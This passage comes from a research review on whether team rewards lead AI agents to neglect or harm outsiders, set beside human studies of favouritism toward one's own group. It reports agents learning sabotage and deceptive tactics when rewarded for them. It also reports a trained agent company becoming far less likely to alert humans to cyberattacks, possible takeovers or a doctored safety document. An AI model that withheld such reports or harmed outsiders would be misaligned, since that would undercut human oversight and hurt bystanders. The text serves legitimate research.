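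Residents saw photographs of nearly all the adults in their community, each with a 500-peso coin on it, and could take or leave each coin. On the coast, Afrocolombians left coins for the Emberá at least as often as for one another. Inland, both groups took more from the other group than from their own. When asked to explain their choices, coastal residents spoke mostly about who needed the money, while many inland Emberá said they had taken from people who refused to help when asked.

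In another game, residents could pay 1,000 pesos to destroy 4,000 pesos of someone else's earnings. At this price, even a mildly hostile resident, with an outsider weight just below minus 0.25, should pay to destroy an outsider's earnings. Yet the typical resident in both communities spent nothing, and those who did pay did not clearly target the other ethnic group. The perceived inequality seems to have affected whom people were willing to take from, without making them want to hurt anyone because of their ethnicity.

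With only two communities, we can't be sure that perceptions of need caused the difference between them. The two ethnic groups were also closer in size and power in the inland district than on the coast, and old quarrels may have differed too. But the interviews support Ross and Pisor's explanation, and the pattern on the coast is hard to explain by a general dislike of outsiders.

### Favouritism across countries

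Some researchers think people rely more on their own group where public institutions can't protect them. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) tested this with 1,850 people. Participants joined artificial teams, competed against a member of the other team for a bonus, and then chose 58 times between acting selfishly and giving up a little to benefit another person.

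Participants in every country favoured their own team. Overall, the odds that they would choose the generous option were 4.57 times higher for an insider than for an outsider. Someone who was generous to outsiders 20% of the time would be generous to insiders about 53% of the time. Generous people discriminated more than selfish ones, perhaps because selfish people gave little to anyone.

Favouritism was stronger where government was less effective, as the theory predicts, but the effect was modest. A country one standard deviation above average in government effectiveness had an odds ratio about 12% lower. Other measures of insecurity gave mixed results. Favouritism was stronger in countries with more COVID deaths, but weaker in those with a heavier historical burden of disease. It was also stronger in more religious and more individualistic countries, the reverse of what Rahal and Schulze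 Spüntrup had predicted. With only 20 countries, these influences are hard to separate.

These teams were artificial, and the results for real nations are more mixed. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reanalyses data from 18,411 people in 42 societies who could cooperate with compatriots, foreigners or strangers of unknown nationality. On average they favoured compatriots, but 32% cooperated less with compatriots than with the others. About 48% cooperated most with compatriots, and 20% didn't discriminate between compatriots and foreigners.

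The same work compares cooperation with behaviour in contests where people could attack others or defend themselves. In these contests, people can be more aggressive towards insiders than towards outsiders, which is the "nasty neighbour" effect of the title. Across 35 countries, how strongly people favoured insiders when cooperating had almost no correlation (0.02) with how much more they attacked insiders than outsiders.

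### Ranking the causes

The table ranks the proposed causes by the strength of the evidence that they affect the treatment of outsiders at all, starting with the strongest.

| Cause | Situation or individual | Effect on favouritism | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting return only from insiders | Situation, through people's beliefs | Strong evidence | None predicted |
| Perceived need and inequality | Situation | Moderate evidence, from two communities | None found when harm was costly |
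| Bad treatment by an out-group member | Situation | One controlled experiment | Plausible from feuds, but untested here |
| Threat and live conflict | Situation, though people feel threat differently | Mixed | Suggestive records of violence |
| Weak institutions | Situation | Small, inconsistent correlations | Not measured |
| Oxytocin, stress and testosterone | Individual | Weak | Weak, and clearest under competition |

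Ranking them by evidence of hostility instead would move expected return to the bottom and bad treatment and threat to the top. Even for those top two, the evidence comes mostly from feuds and wars, where attackers may also want safety, land or revenge on a particular person.

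## What a team reward tells an agent about outsiders

A plain team reward gives outsiders zero weight, because it adds up the team's results and leaves out everyone else. We can see this in the formula the developer wrote, whereas with people, researchers have to infer the weight from behaviour. A trained agent may still end up giving outsiders some other weight, but the formula shows which acts earn more reward during training.

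Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, reward teams of language models in this way:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's text allowance used)

S is 1 if any agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its allowance earns 0.875, whether or not it slowed down someone else's server.

### When a harmful act pays

Suppose four agents share a computing cluster with other users. One agent can spend three minutes rearranging the queue so that its team's jobs run first. This saves the team six minutes, or a minute and a half per agent, and delays the other users by a combined ten minutes.

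In general, an act costs the agent c, brings its team of n a total of B in equal shares, and costs outsiders d. Whether the act pays depends on the reward:

| What the reward counts | The act pays if | In the example | Jumps the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own result | B/n > c | 1.5 > 3 | no |
| The team's total | B > c | 6 > 3 | yes |
| The team's total, and outsiders at weight w = 0.5 | B > c + wd | 6 > 8 | no |
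| The team's total, and outsiders at weight w = −0.5 | B > c + wd | 6 > −2 | yes |

The outsiders' loss doesn't appear in either of the first two conditions, so an agent rewarded for its own result also ignores outsiders. It would jump the queue if that took it only one minute. Team reward raises the limit on what an agent will give up for its team from B/n to B, or from 1.5 to 6 minutes in the example. If 100 agents shared the same six minutes, the limit would rise from about four seconds to six minutes.

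Many acts in this range are harmless, and they are why developers use team rewards. Jha and colleagues gave each agent in a team of four a private number and asked for a sorted list of all four. Sending a number used up some of the sender's allowance and helped only its teammates. When each agent earned reward only for its own list, many learned to stay silent, and teams succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 93% when they shared a reward. The two rewards worked about equally well in a maze that any agent could solve alone, because agents there could use each other's reports to earn their own rewards.

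Team reward can also prevent harm. An agent rewarded for its own result would take two minutes from its teammates to save itself one, because their time counts for nothing in its reward, just like an outsider's. Rewarding the agent for the team's total removes that incentive by counting teammates' time as much as its own, but outsiders' time still counts for nothing.

### One token under five rewards

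The IPD-MD game of Halevy and colleagues separates the possible rewards more clearly. As before, a token is worth 2 to its owner if kept, and pays 1 to each of three insiders, including the contributor, if put in either pool. The harmful pool also takes 1 from each of three outsiders. A contributor therefore gives up 2 and gets back 1, while the team as a whole receives 3.

| What the reward counts | Keep | Harmless pool | Harmful pool | Best choice |
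|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own payoff | 2 | 1 | 1 | keep |
| The team's total | 2 | 3 | 3 | either pool |
| The team's total, and outsiders at weight 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | harmless pool |
| Both teams' total | 2 | 3 | 0 | harmless pool |
| The team's total minus the other team's | 2 | 3 | 6 | harmful pool |

An agent that gives outsiders any positive weight w will choose the harmless pool, as most people do in this game. But a small weight protects outsiders only if the harmless pool is available. Without it, contributing is worth 3 − 3w and keeping is worth 2, so the agent will harm outsiders if w is below one third.

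A small change in payoffs would also break the tie in the second row. If the harmless pool gave each insider 0.9 instead of 1, the team-rewarded agent would take 3 from outsiders to gain 0.3 for its team. Exact ties are probably rare in real tasks, because asking permission or cleaning up afterwards usually takes at least a little time.

Weisel also had people play in groups of six, with pools that paid 0.5 to each insider. The group's total is still 3, so a team-rewarded agent would choose as before. An agent rewarded for its own payoff would lose 1.5 rather than 1 by contributing. In the version where one pool helps outsiders for free, the team reward is again the same whether or not the agent helps them, so a team-rewarded agent has no reason to do so.

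### How outsiders come to harm

In the queue example, the delay to other users is a side effect. The team doesn't benefit from the delay itself, and the agent would lose nothing by using an equally quick method that avoided it.

Outsiders are in more danger when they compete with the team for something. Suppose a fraction k of the outsiders' loss, d, goes to the team. Then B = kd, and a team-rewarded agent acts whenever kd > c. A hostile agent with an outsider weight of −k would act under the same condition if its team gained nothing. For example, if the team receives half of any processor time that other users lose, an agent with no ill will towards them would give up nearly five hours of its own to deprive them of ten.

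An observer could tell the two agents apart by adding processors until nobody has to compete for them. The indifferent agent then stops, because k has fallen to zero, while the hostile one continues. Similarly, in Lehmann and Feldman's model of war, belligerence can't spread when winners take no places from the losers.

If a team's reward depends on its standing relative to outsiders, it gains from their losses, and more processors would not remove the incentive to harm them. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, describe a competitive player as one who wants the largest possible gap between its own payoff and the other player's. Such a team gains as much by making its rival lose a point as by earning one, so it will do whichever is easier. Many games that researchers use for training have this structure. Du,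 Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the example of two teams that cooperate internally while each team's gain is the other's loss.

Current methods for training language-model teams include a comparison that looks like such a contest. Jha and colleagues let eight teams attempt the same problem and compute for each team

advantage = (team's reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation

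Training makes everything a team wrote more likely if the team's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Jha and colleagues compare teams with one another, but each team works on its own copy of the problem and can't affect the others' scores, so the comparison gives it no reason to harm them. Zarov and colleagues make a similar comparison among 16 attempts.

That would change if a developer put the eight teams in one shared environment. If every team earned 0.8, each would have an advantage of zero. But if one team sabotaged the other seven so that they earned 0.4, its advantage would rise above 2 while its own reward stayed at 0.8. Training would reinforce the sabotage, even though the reward formula has no term for other teams.

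### Formulas that give outsiders a weight

Some researchers write the weights into the reward deliberately. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, mix three rewards:

reward = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × population average

The three shares, ψ, φ and ω, add up to 1, and an agent with ω = 0 gives outsiders no weight. Suppose there are two teams of three, and an agent's reward is half its team's average and half the population's average. A point for a teammate adds 1/6 through the team average and 1/12 through the population average, for a total of 1/4. A point for an outsider adds only 1/12. The agent therefore gives an outsider one third the weight of a teammate, which is just enough to stop it from preferring the harmful pool to keeping its token.

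With five teams of three, the population average covers 15 agents, so the same half share gives each outsider only one sixth of an insider's weight. A developer who wants to protect outsiders to the same degree must raise ω as the population grows.

Radke and colleagues also calculate when agents should cooperate if they don't know whom they will meet. A cooperator gives up c and the other player gains b. An agent rewarded for the population average should always cooperate, and one rewarded for its own result never should. An agent rewarded only for its team should cooperate if its chance of meeting a teammate is above 2c/(b + c). With b = 5 and c = 1, that is one third. If teammates are rarer than that, the agent does better by never cooperating, even with teammates. Giving outsiders no weight can therefore reduce cooperation within the team too, unless its members can recognise each other.

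None of these mixtures can produce hostility as long as the shares are positive. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, cover the whole range with a single number λ:

reward = own result + λ × average result of the others

Suppose an agent's reward is its own result plus λ times the other agents' average result. At λ = 0, the agent is selfish. At λ = 1, it values the others' average result as much as its own, and at λ = −1, it counts their average loss as an equal gain for itself. If every agent has λ = −1, the rewards always sum to zero. If every agent in a group of n has λ = n − 1, each receives the group's total, which is a plain team reward.

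Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent gives the same weight, λ, to everyone it meets. Their formula therefore doesn't fit a parochial altruist, which needs one weight for insiders and another for outsiders. If an agent gave a weight of 1 to one companion and −1 to another, a single λ might come out near zero and make the agent look selfish. Villin and Dimitrakakis also show that observers can separate an agent's own aims from its altruism by watching it in several groups. With the same method, an observer could estimate the two weights separately by sorting those groups into insiders and outsiders.

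McKee and colleagues instead give each agent a target for how rewards should be divided. They express the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own as an angle. The target is 0° for a selfish agent, 45° (equal rewards) for a "prosocial" one, and 90° for an altruistic one. The agent receives its own reward minus a penalty for missing the target.

The labels "prosocial" and "selfish" can mislead, because both kinds of agent can have a reason to harm others, which neither label implies. If a prosocial agent earns 5 while the others average 10, the angle is about 63°, and the agent could remove its penalty by reducing the others' average to 5. The selfish agent's penalty also shrinks when the others earn less.

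### Group selection without the war

Training on team results resembles group selection because it makes the habits of successful teams more common. Zarov and colleagues compare their model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to a gene pool in which successful roles spread. But training lacks most of what made hostility useful in Choi and Bowles's simulation.

| In the war model | In training on a plain team reward |
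|---|---|
| Traits of successful groups spread | The same happens |
| Altruists do worse than selfish group-mates | All teammates receive the same reward |
| The winners' children take the losers' places | Nothing similar happens unless teams compete |
| Fighters risk dying before they have children | An agent's loss counts only if it lowers the team's result |
| Groups go to war when they are unevenly matched | Teams have nobody to fight unless the task includes opponents |
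| Parochials refuse to trade | Refusing a profitable trade lowers the reward |

The second row matters most. With a team reward, altruists don't suffer losses that conquest must offset, so helpful habits can spread without an enemy. This also solves Darwin's puzzle for agents that share weights with their teammates, because a brave agent leaves no fewer copies of itself than a cautious one.

The same feature could make violence easier to learn if a task does set teams against each other. Unlike a simulated fighter who dies, an agent eliminated halfway through a game loses nothing of its own, and if its team wins, training reinforces what it did. Self-sacrificing attacks should therefore spread more easily among team-rewarded agents than among the simulated fighters.

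Developers often train competing teams by having copies of one policy play each other, which makes the teams evenly matched. In the simulation, a built-in rule made evenly matched groups avoid war, but agents would have to learn to do so from the reward. If the reward is the gap between the two teams' scores, a fight in which each side loses ten points doesn't change the reward, so the agents have no reason to learn to avoid it.

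A plain team reward also discourages agents from refusing to trade with outsiders, which was the clearest sign of hostility in the simulation. If such trade benefits the team, refusing it lowers the team's reward.

### What an agent learns from the incentive

If nothing an agent does in training affects outsiders, d is zero and w drops out of the condition for acting. Agents with outsider weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 then make the same choices and earn the same reward, so training cannot select among them. How an agent later treats outsiders would depend on its earlier training or on side effects of what it learned.

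When the agent's acts affect outsiders, a plain team reward favours giving their welfare a weight of zero over a positive or negative one. In the queue example, an agent that spares the other users forgoes three minutes for its team. A hostile agent that uses three minutes to delay them, with no gain to its team, also loses its team three minutes. Training should therefore reduce spite as well as kindness. In one test of Zarov and colleagues' agents, spending against a rival team fell during most of training, although the agents had not trained on that game.

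This pressure works only if teams differ. As Jha and colleagues point out, behaviour shared by successful and failed teams cancels out when training compares them. If all eight teams jump the queue, or none do, the comparison neither reinforces nor discourages queue-jumping. A considerate model could therefore stay considerate through a good deal of team training because none of its copies behaved rudely.

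Luck can also obscure the incentive. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that a shared reward reflects every teammate's luck, so it gets noisier as the team grows. For one role, estimates of the agent's own contribution were 41% as noisy as the shared reward in teams of three and 9% as noisy in teams of nine. In the larger teams, agents learned faster from these estimates than from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. If a harmful shortcut saves a large team a few minutes, the benefit may therefore be too small to show up in the team's results. Training may also reinforce a pointless harm because the team that committed it happened to do well.

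A larger team can also help agents learn. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) considers a world where an agent must visit one place before anyone can collect a reward at another. An agent on its own earns nothing for the visit. If it has teammates, one of them may already be waiting at the other place, so the visit brings a shared reward at once, and this is more likely in a larger team. The condition B > c is the same for small and large teams, but agents may discover the useful act much sooner in a large one.

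An agent may apply a well-learned habit even in situations where its reward doesn't favor it. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) reports that team-rewarded agents cooperated with non-teammates even when refusing would have earned them more reward. A general habit of cooperating may be easier to learn than one with an exception for outsiders. Harmful habits could carry over in the same way. An agent that had learned to push rivals off a crowded computing cluster might keep doing so when there were enough processors for everyone.

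## What team-rewarded learning agents have done

Researchers have trained teams of agents in simulated games for years, and more recently teams of language models. How the agents treated outsiders depended heavily on the game. The agents shot opponents when hits earned reward, often helped outsiders when helping required little of them, and kept an outsider from food when there wasn't enough for everyone.

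### A game that pays for aggression

In *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, Deka and Sycara (2020) built FortAttack, a game in which five guards defend a fort against five attackers. Any agent can kill an opponent with a laser. The attackers win if one of them reaches the fort, and the guards win if they kill all the attackers or keep them out until the time limit.

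At first the agents moved and fired at random. The guards then learned to fire constantly in front of the fort, the attackers learned to slip round the side, and the guards learned to spread out. Eventually the attackers learned to deceive the guards. Most advanced on the right and drew the guards' fire, while one waited on the left for a chance to get through. This looks a lot like parochial altruism, since some agents die for their side while attacking the other.

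But Deka and Sycara had rewarded aggression directly. An agent gained reward for hitting an opponent, and the opponent lost some. When the last attacker died, the surviving guards received a large bonus. The guards could have won by keeping the attackers away, but killing them earned more reward. Deka and Sycara also penalized attackers more than guards for missed shots, because otherwise the attackers always won.

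FortAttack isn't a pure case of team reward either, because only the attacker that reaches the fort is rewarded for getting there. The decoy tactic may have spread because all the attackers share one set of weights, so reinforcing what the successful attacker did also changes how the others behave. The game shows that agents can learn sophisticated teamwork against opponents when harming them is rewarded, but it includes no bystanders and doesn't show that teamwork makes agents aggressive.

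### Helping outsiders in shared dilemmas

Radke and colleagues studied teams that were not direct opponents. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* reports their first experiments, in which 30 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2, 5 or 10, depending on the experiment. Each agent's reward was its team's average payoff, so outsiders' payoffs did not count. Agents could see which team their partner belonged to, but not who the partner was or how it had behaved before.

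With five teams of six, the agents learned almost at once to cooperate with teammates. They also cooperated with outsiders when the benefit was 5, but not when it was 2, although each time they did so their team lost 1 and gained nothing directly. An agent that cooperated out of concern for outsiders would need an outsider weight above 0.2 at a benefit of 5, and above 0.5 at a benefit of 2.

The reward gave the agents no such concern, so the cooperation needs another explanation. Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing rewards makes the rewards less variable, and that meetings with teammates strongly reinforce cooperation. The payoffs support the second idea. At a benefit of 5, cooperating with a teammate raises the team's total by 4, while cooperating with an outsider lowers it by only 1. If an agent's network doesn't fully separate the two cases, the larger gain will tend to make it cooperate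 in both. At a benefit of 2, the gain and the loss are both 1, so the gain no longer outweighs the loss.

Retaliation is a less likely explanation because the agents couldn't see how their partners had behaved, although they might still have adjusted to each other over many rounds of training.

Radke and colleagues later placed 25 agents in five teams and varied how much an agent gave up by cooperating and how likely it was to meet a teammate. Agents rewarded only for their own results quickly learned to refuse to cooperate with anyone. Agents rewarded for their team's results learned to cooperate in five of nine versions, although cooperating had the higher calculated expected reward in only one. They cooperated less when they had to give up more, which fits the explanation above. Outsiders therefore did better against team-rewarded agents than against self-rewarded ones, although neither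 reward counted outsiders' results.

Both sets of experiments also used a more complicated game called Cleanup. Six agents share a river and an orchard. Picking an apple earns 1 point, but apples grow only if an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent scores more by picking while others clean.

Radke and colleagues divided the six agents into three pairs and varied how much of each agent's reward came from its own apples, its pair's and everyone's.

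| Share of reward from self / pair / everyone | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 249.8 |

Agents that shared everything equally did worst of these four. Adding a little self-interest raised the average reward by 33%. Mixing self-interest with the pair's interest raised it by 30%, even though this mix gave other pairs no weight. Agents rewarded only for their pair's results also did at least 30% better than agents that shared everything equally.

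The difference came from how the agents divided the work. Under full sharing, four agents typically cleaned and only two picked, although two cleaners were enough. The cleaners received a steady share of the pickers' apples whatever they did, so they had little incentive to learn that picking would be more useful. A small personal reward led two of them to pick instead. When the agents were in teams of two, two teams each learned to have one cleaner and one picker, while both members of the third team picked. Radke and colleagues suspect that credit assignment gets harder as more agents share rewards.

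These results count against the prediction that team reward makes agents harm outsiders. A team that is indifferent to outsiders can still benefit them, because when it cleans the river, apples grow for everyone. Giving every agent an equal stake in everyone's welfare can even leave them all worse off, if it prevents them from learning to do their jobs.

The outsiders were not treated equally, though. If all the pickers did equally well, members of the pair with no cleaner earned about twice as much as members of the other pairs. That pair withheld help while benefiting from the other teams' work. Agents could also zap each other with a punishing beam, but they rarely did, so *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* leaves the beam out of its analysis. Neither Cleanup experiment measured harm to outsiders separately, and a pair couldn't keep the benefits of a clean river to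 itself.

### Alliances that shut someone out

In those experiments, the researchers decided who belonged to which team. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, studied agents that had to form alliances themselves. During training, the agents shared different amounts of reward in each episode and had only unreliable information about who was sharing with whom, so they had to work out from others' behaviour who was a friend. In the tests, Baker removed the sharing, so every agent played for itself.

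In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with partners that cooperated and defect against those that defected. Agents that shared rewards equally with certain partners, and knew exactly who those partners were, never learned to do this. They could decide how to treat a partner without watching what it did. Ordinary team rewards are usually shared this way among known teammates, so they may give agents little practice in returning an outsider's cooperation.

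Baker then tested whether agents could maintain an alliance. In a five-player game called Prisoner's Buddy, two agents that choose each other earn 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2 points, and the agent it chose gains 1. Agents trained only on their own reward failed to pair up. Agents trained with Baker's method formed pairs that often lasted nearly the whole game.

A third game, Oasis, shows more clearly what an alliance can do to an outsider. Three simulated creatures lose health over time and recover it by eating, but there is only enough food for two. They can also attack each other. An agent earns 1 point for each moment it stays alive. If it dies, it loses many points and returns at the edge of the area.

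Self-rewarded agents died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three. Agents trained with Baker's method died less often, but in some cases a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths. Two agents had formed a coalition and mostly kept the third away from the food. Baker also trained two agents as a fixed team against a third, and the pair consistently controlled the food.

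Du and colleagues note that researchers often judge cooperation by adding up the rewards of all agents. By that measure the Oasis alliance is an improvement, since fewer agents die, but the excluded agent may be no better off. If its share of the deaths rises from a third to 90%, total deaths must fall by more than about 63% for it to die less often than it did among selfish agents.

This is serious harm, but the pair needn't be hostile to cause it. Driving the third agent away leaves more food for the other two, so they would do it even if they gave its losses no weight. As with the processors in the previous section, providing enough food for all three would show whether the pair was hostile or only indifferent. A shared reward also doesn't explain the alliance in Baker's main test, because each agent was playing for itself by then. The fixed team did share a reward, but a pair gains from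 controlling scarce food whether or not its members share a reward.

Baker's method used only positive weights, so agents never gained directly from each other's losses. In later experiments that added negative weights during training, the agents more reliably learned to track one another's reputations. Some practice with hostile partners might therefore help agents learn whom to trust.

### Selection between groups that never meet

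In Choi and Bowles's simulation, altruism spread because groups with more fighters conquered other groups. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) showed in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* that selection between groups can produce cooperation among learning agents without conquest.

They drew players from a population of 50 and had them play two games in groups of five: Cleanup and Harvest, in which apples stop growing back if players pick too many in one place. Each agent's reward was its own score plus a bonus that a small neural network, called a reward network, calculated from how well all five players had been doing.

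All five players in a game used the same reward network, which determined what they valued. Reward networks spread if the groups that used them earned more in total. Each agent's policy, which determined how it pursued what it valued, spread according to what that agent earned for itself.

Groups without reward networks earned almost nothing in Cleanup and about 400 points in Harvest, because their members picked the apples too fast. Giving each agent its own reward network made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest, because selfish networks outcompeted the others. Groups with shared networks did about as well as agents with hand-designed social preferences. Individual networks could match shared ones only when Wang and colleagues grouped cooperative agents together.

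As the evolutionary account predicts, selection between groups made agents value what was good for their companions. The account also relies on groups attacking each other, but that was unnecessary here because the program copied successful reward networks directly.

Since the groups never met, the experiment can't show how the agents would have treated outsiders. The agents also had no lasting group to be loyal to, because the program kept reshuffling them. Wang and colleagues point out that this differs from standard group selection, in which the same individuals stay together.

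An agent could fine another player, giving up 1 point to take away 50. This would be worthwhile for any agent that gave the victim's points a weight below minus 0.02. In Harvest, agents with individual reward networks fined others more than agents whose shared network responded to past rewards. Some of these fines may have been self-interested, since a fine could also deter a rival from taking too many apples.

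### Conventions that strangers can't follow

Agents can also harm outsiders without placing a low value on their welfare. Suppose two robots often meet in a narrow warehouse aisle. Each can keep to its left or right, and either works if both do the same. Robots trained together will settle on one side and stop colliding. If another company's robots have settled on the other side, the two fleets will collide whenever they meet.

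If each fleet picks its side by chance, half of all pairs of fleets will clash. With ten equally good conventions to choose from, nine in ten pairs will clash. This can happen even if the robots are neither hostile nor indifferent to the other fleet. Adding the other company's losses to the reward wouldn't help if the robots never met its fleet in training, because they couldn't have learned what to do. They need to train with partners that follow different conventions.

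In a related argument, Baker says that if agents meet only cooperative partners in training, developers have no guarantee of how the agents will respond to one that refuses to cooperate. The agents could let themselves be exploited, or do something harmful that nobody anticipated.

Jha and colleagues gave their language-model agents random names in every attempt and listed the teammates in a different order for each agent. This was meant to prevent one kind of private convention, such as always having the agent with a particular name collect everyone's results. The agents learned to work in larger teams than they had trained in, from four members up to sixteen. But every member was a copy of the same model, so success in a larger team isn't evidence that they could work with strangers. Chen and colleagues also had one model play every member of a team during training.

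Zarov and colleagues saw conventions develop in the teams they trained to run as small companies. Early in training, agents gave colleagues' messages an average of about 0.5 thumbs-up reactions per attempt, mostly to show that they had read them. By the end, the average was about eight. Agents also came to use other emoji in regular ways, such as to mark questions, alarms and bad news. Their private reasoning became terser, with fewer words such as "a" and "the". A human newcomer could probably follow most of this, because the model had learned from human writing before it joined a team. Agents that learn entirely from each other don't share that background with people.

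Skill at working in these teams may also be specific to the model that learned it. The model that Zarov and colleagues trained did better as a company of agents than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, while two other models without this training did worse as a company on 12 of the 16. Neither comparison mixed different models in one team, so how well the trained agents would work with unfamiliar agents is unknown.

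### Language models trained as teams

The agents in the older games began with almost no habits, so their behaviour came from the game and the reward. A language model has already learned a great deal about cooperation, rivalry and rules before team training begins, and team reward may strengthen, weaken or not change what it has learned.

Zarov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained their model for 200 steps and tested versions from different points in training, running each scenario 30 times per version. In one scenario, eight agents in two teams could keep their tokens, spend them on their own team, spend them against the other team, or put them in a pool that benefited everyone.

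| Behaviour | Step 50 | In between | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent against the other team | 56% | about 2% at steps 150–165 | 10–12% |
| Contributions to a public good, without punishment | about 50% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | about 50% |
| Agents choosing to cooperate in a stag hunt | 98% | steady fall after step 100 | 56% |
| Runs in which agents reported a possible takeover | 100% | at most 7% from step 100 | at most 7% |
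| Runs in which agents reported a cyberattack | 77% | 0–3% from step 150 | 0% |
| Engineers who reported a doctored safety document | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170 | 53% |

The first row shows the opposite of what we would expect if team reward taught hostility. Most of the early spending on attacks, which Zarov and colleagues describe as spiteful, disappeared. The agents kept many of those tokens and gave others to their own team, but they never put more than 1% into the pool that would also have helped the other team.

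They didn't become more devoted to their own groups in every setting either. In the stag hunt, which needed six of the eight agents to cooperate, they increasingly chose the guaranteed payment. When explaining their reasoning, they focused on the risk that others wouldn't join in and talked no more about self-interest than before. Contributions to the public good stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training when agents could punish each other, but were much less reliable when they couldn't.

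Another scenario tested self-sacrifice directly. Eight crew members shared a limited air supply, and two had to leave and die for the rest to survive. Some agents volunteered at every stage of training, and by the middle of training fewer died unnecessarily. But in two of the 30 runs at step 200, the crew drew lots, most of the agents chosen refused to go, nobody took their places, and the air ran out.

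Yet on their training tasks, the same agents increasingly offered to help their teammates. Shared reward seems to have taught them to help when helping improved the result, without making them generally willing to sacrifice for a group. Parochial altruism requires both that willingness and hostility to outsiders, and neither grew steadily in these tests.

The last three rows of the table are more worrying because they show how far reporting to humans fell. In the cyberattack scenario, agents considered alerting humans in nearly every run until late in training, but they almost never alerted them after step 150. By step 200, at least one agent considered doing so in only 70% of runs.

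We can't attribute these changes to team reward. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on individual rewards, and the earliest version they compare had already completed 50 training steps. They also cite experiments in which single agents report wrongdoing less often when tasks are more complex or offer alternatives to reporting. The training deadline might have contributed too, since writing to an outsider takes time away from the task.

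Other training methods might preserve more of a model's earlier habits. Chen and colleagues reward individual messages for sharing or requesting useful information, and add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's general abilities, but it could also slow the loss of other habits, such as reporting to humans.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) varies team reward more systematically. It raises the weight on the team's result from 0 to 1 and records whether agents seek information, keep their individual reward and make choices it classes as unsafe. Moving Anthropic's Fable from individual to team reward increased its rate of information-seeking by 64 percentage points. The same change increased information-seeking by 39 points and team success by 29 points for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, and reduced its unsafe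 choices by 39 points.

Not every model responded in the same direction. The models come from several competing companies, and no one research group could have retrained all of them, so the experiment tests how finished models respond when a task offers a team reward, not what they learn from being trained on one. The reduction in unsafe choices is encouraging, but an unsafe choice doesn't necessarily harm anyone outside the team.

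### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates team reward as a cause of harm to outsiders. Each lacks either a suitable comparison or a suitable victim.

| Experiment | Agents | Weight on outsiders in the reward | Compares team with individual reward | Measures harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortAttack, Deka and Sycara | 5 against 5 | Negative, through payment for hits | No | Yes, but only to opponents |
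| Prisoner's dilemma, *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* | 30 | Zero | Yes | Only refusals to help |
| Cleanup, Radke and colleagues | 6 | Zero or positive | Yes | Only total reward and inequality |
| Oasis, Baker | 3 | Zero in the main test | Partly | Yes, deaths |
| Cleanup and Harvest, Wang and colleagues | 5 at a time, from 50 | No outsiders present | Yes | No |
| Number sorting and maze, Jha and colleagues | 4, tested with up to 16 | No outsiders present | Yes | No |
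| Company of agents, Zarov and colleagues | Up to 9 | Zero | No | Yes, in separate tests |

Jha and colleagues already have much of what a better experiment would need. They trained the same small models on team reward, on individual reward and alone, using the same problems and equal amounts of computation. Their agents also share a server that can handle a limited number of requests at once. To stop any agent from monopolising it, they capped each request at 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text.

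An experimenter could add some outside users to this server and let the agents exceed the cap, which would delay those users. The experiment would need one version in which exceeding the cap speeds up the team's work, one in which it makes no difference to the team, and one in which it slows the team down. The experimenter would measure the delay to outside users before, during and after training, and repeat the procedure several times to rule out chance.

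If team-rewarded agents delayed outsiders more than individually rewarded agents did, but only when this helped the team, team reward would have increased harm through indifference. If they deliberately delayed outsiders even when this slowed their own team, that would be evidence of hostility. A fourth group of agents, whose reward also fell when outside users were delayed, would show whether a developer can prevent the harm by changing the reward formula.

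Some of the teams should train without any outside users and meet them only in the final test. This would show whether ordinary teamwork changes how agents treat people they have never met, not just what agents learn when harming outsiders earns reward. The instructions should also avoid calling the outside users a rival team, because the label alone might change how a language model treats them.

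## Group bias in language-model agents

Language models can favour a group without ever having been rewarded for helping it. In the experiments in this section, researchers tell an already trained model that it belongs to a group, so any favouritism comes from its training text, the label in the prompt, or the behaviour it has seen from other members.

### Learning "us" and "them" from human text

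Language models first learn to predict text written by people, who write differently about "us" and "them". In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which are trained only to predict text, favoured the in-group and disparaged the out-group. So did some of the models trained further to follow instructions or match people's preferences.

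The team also examined two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* reports that the chatbots' sentences about an in-group were 80% more likely to be positive, close to the 86% for human users. The chatbots' sentences about an out-group were 57% more likely to be negative, well below the 158% for human users.

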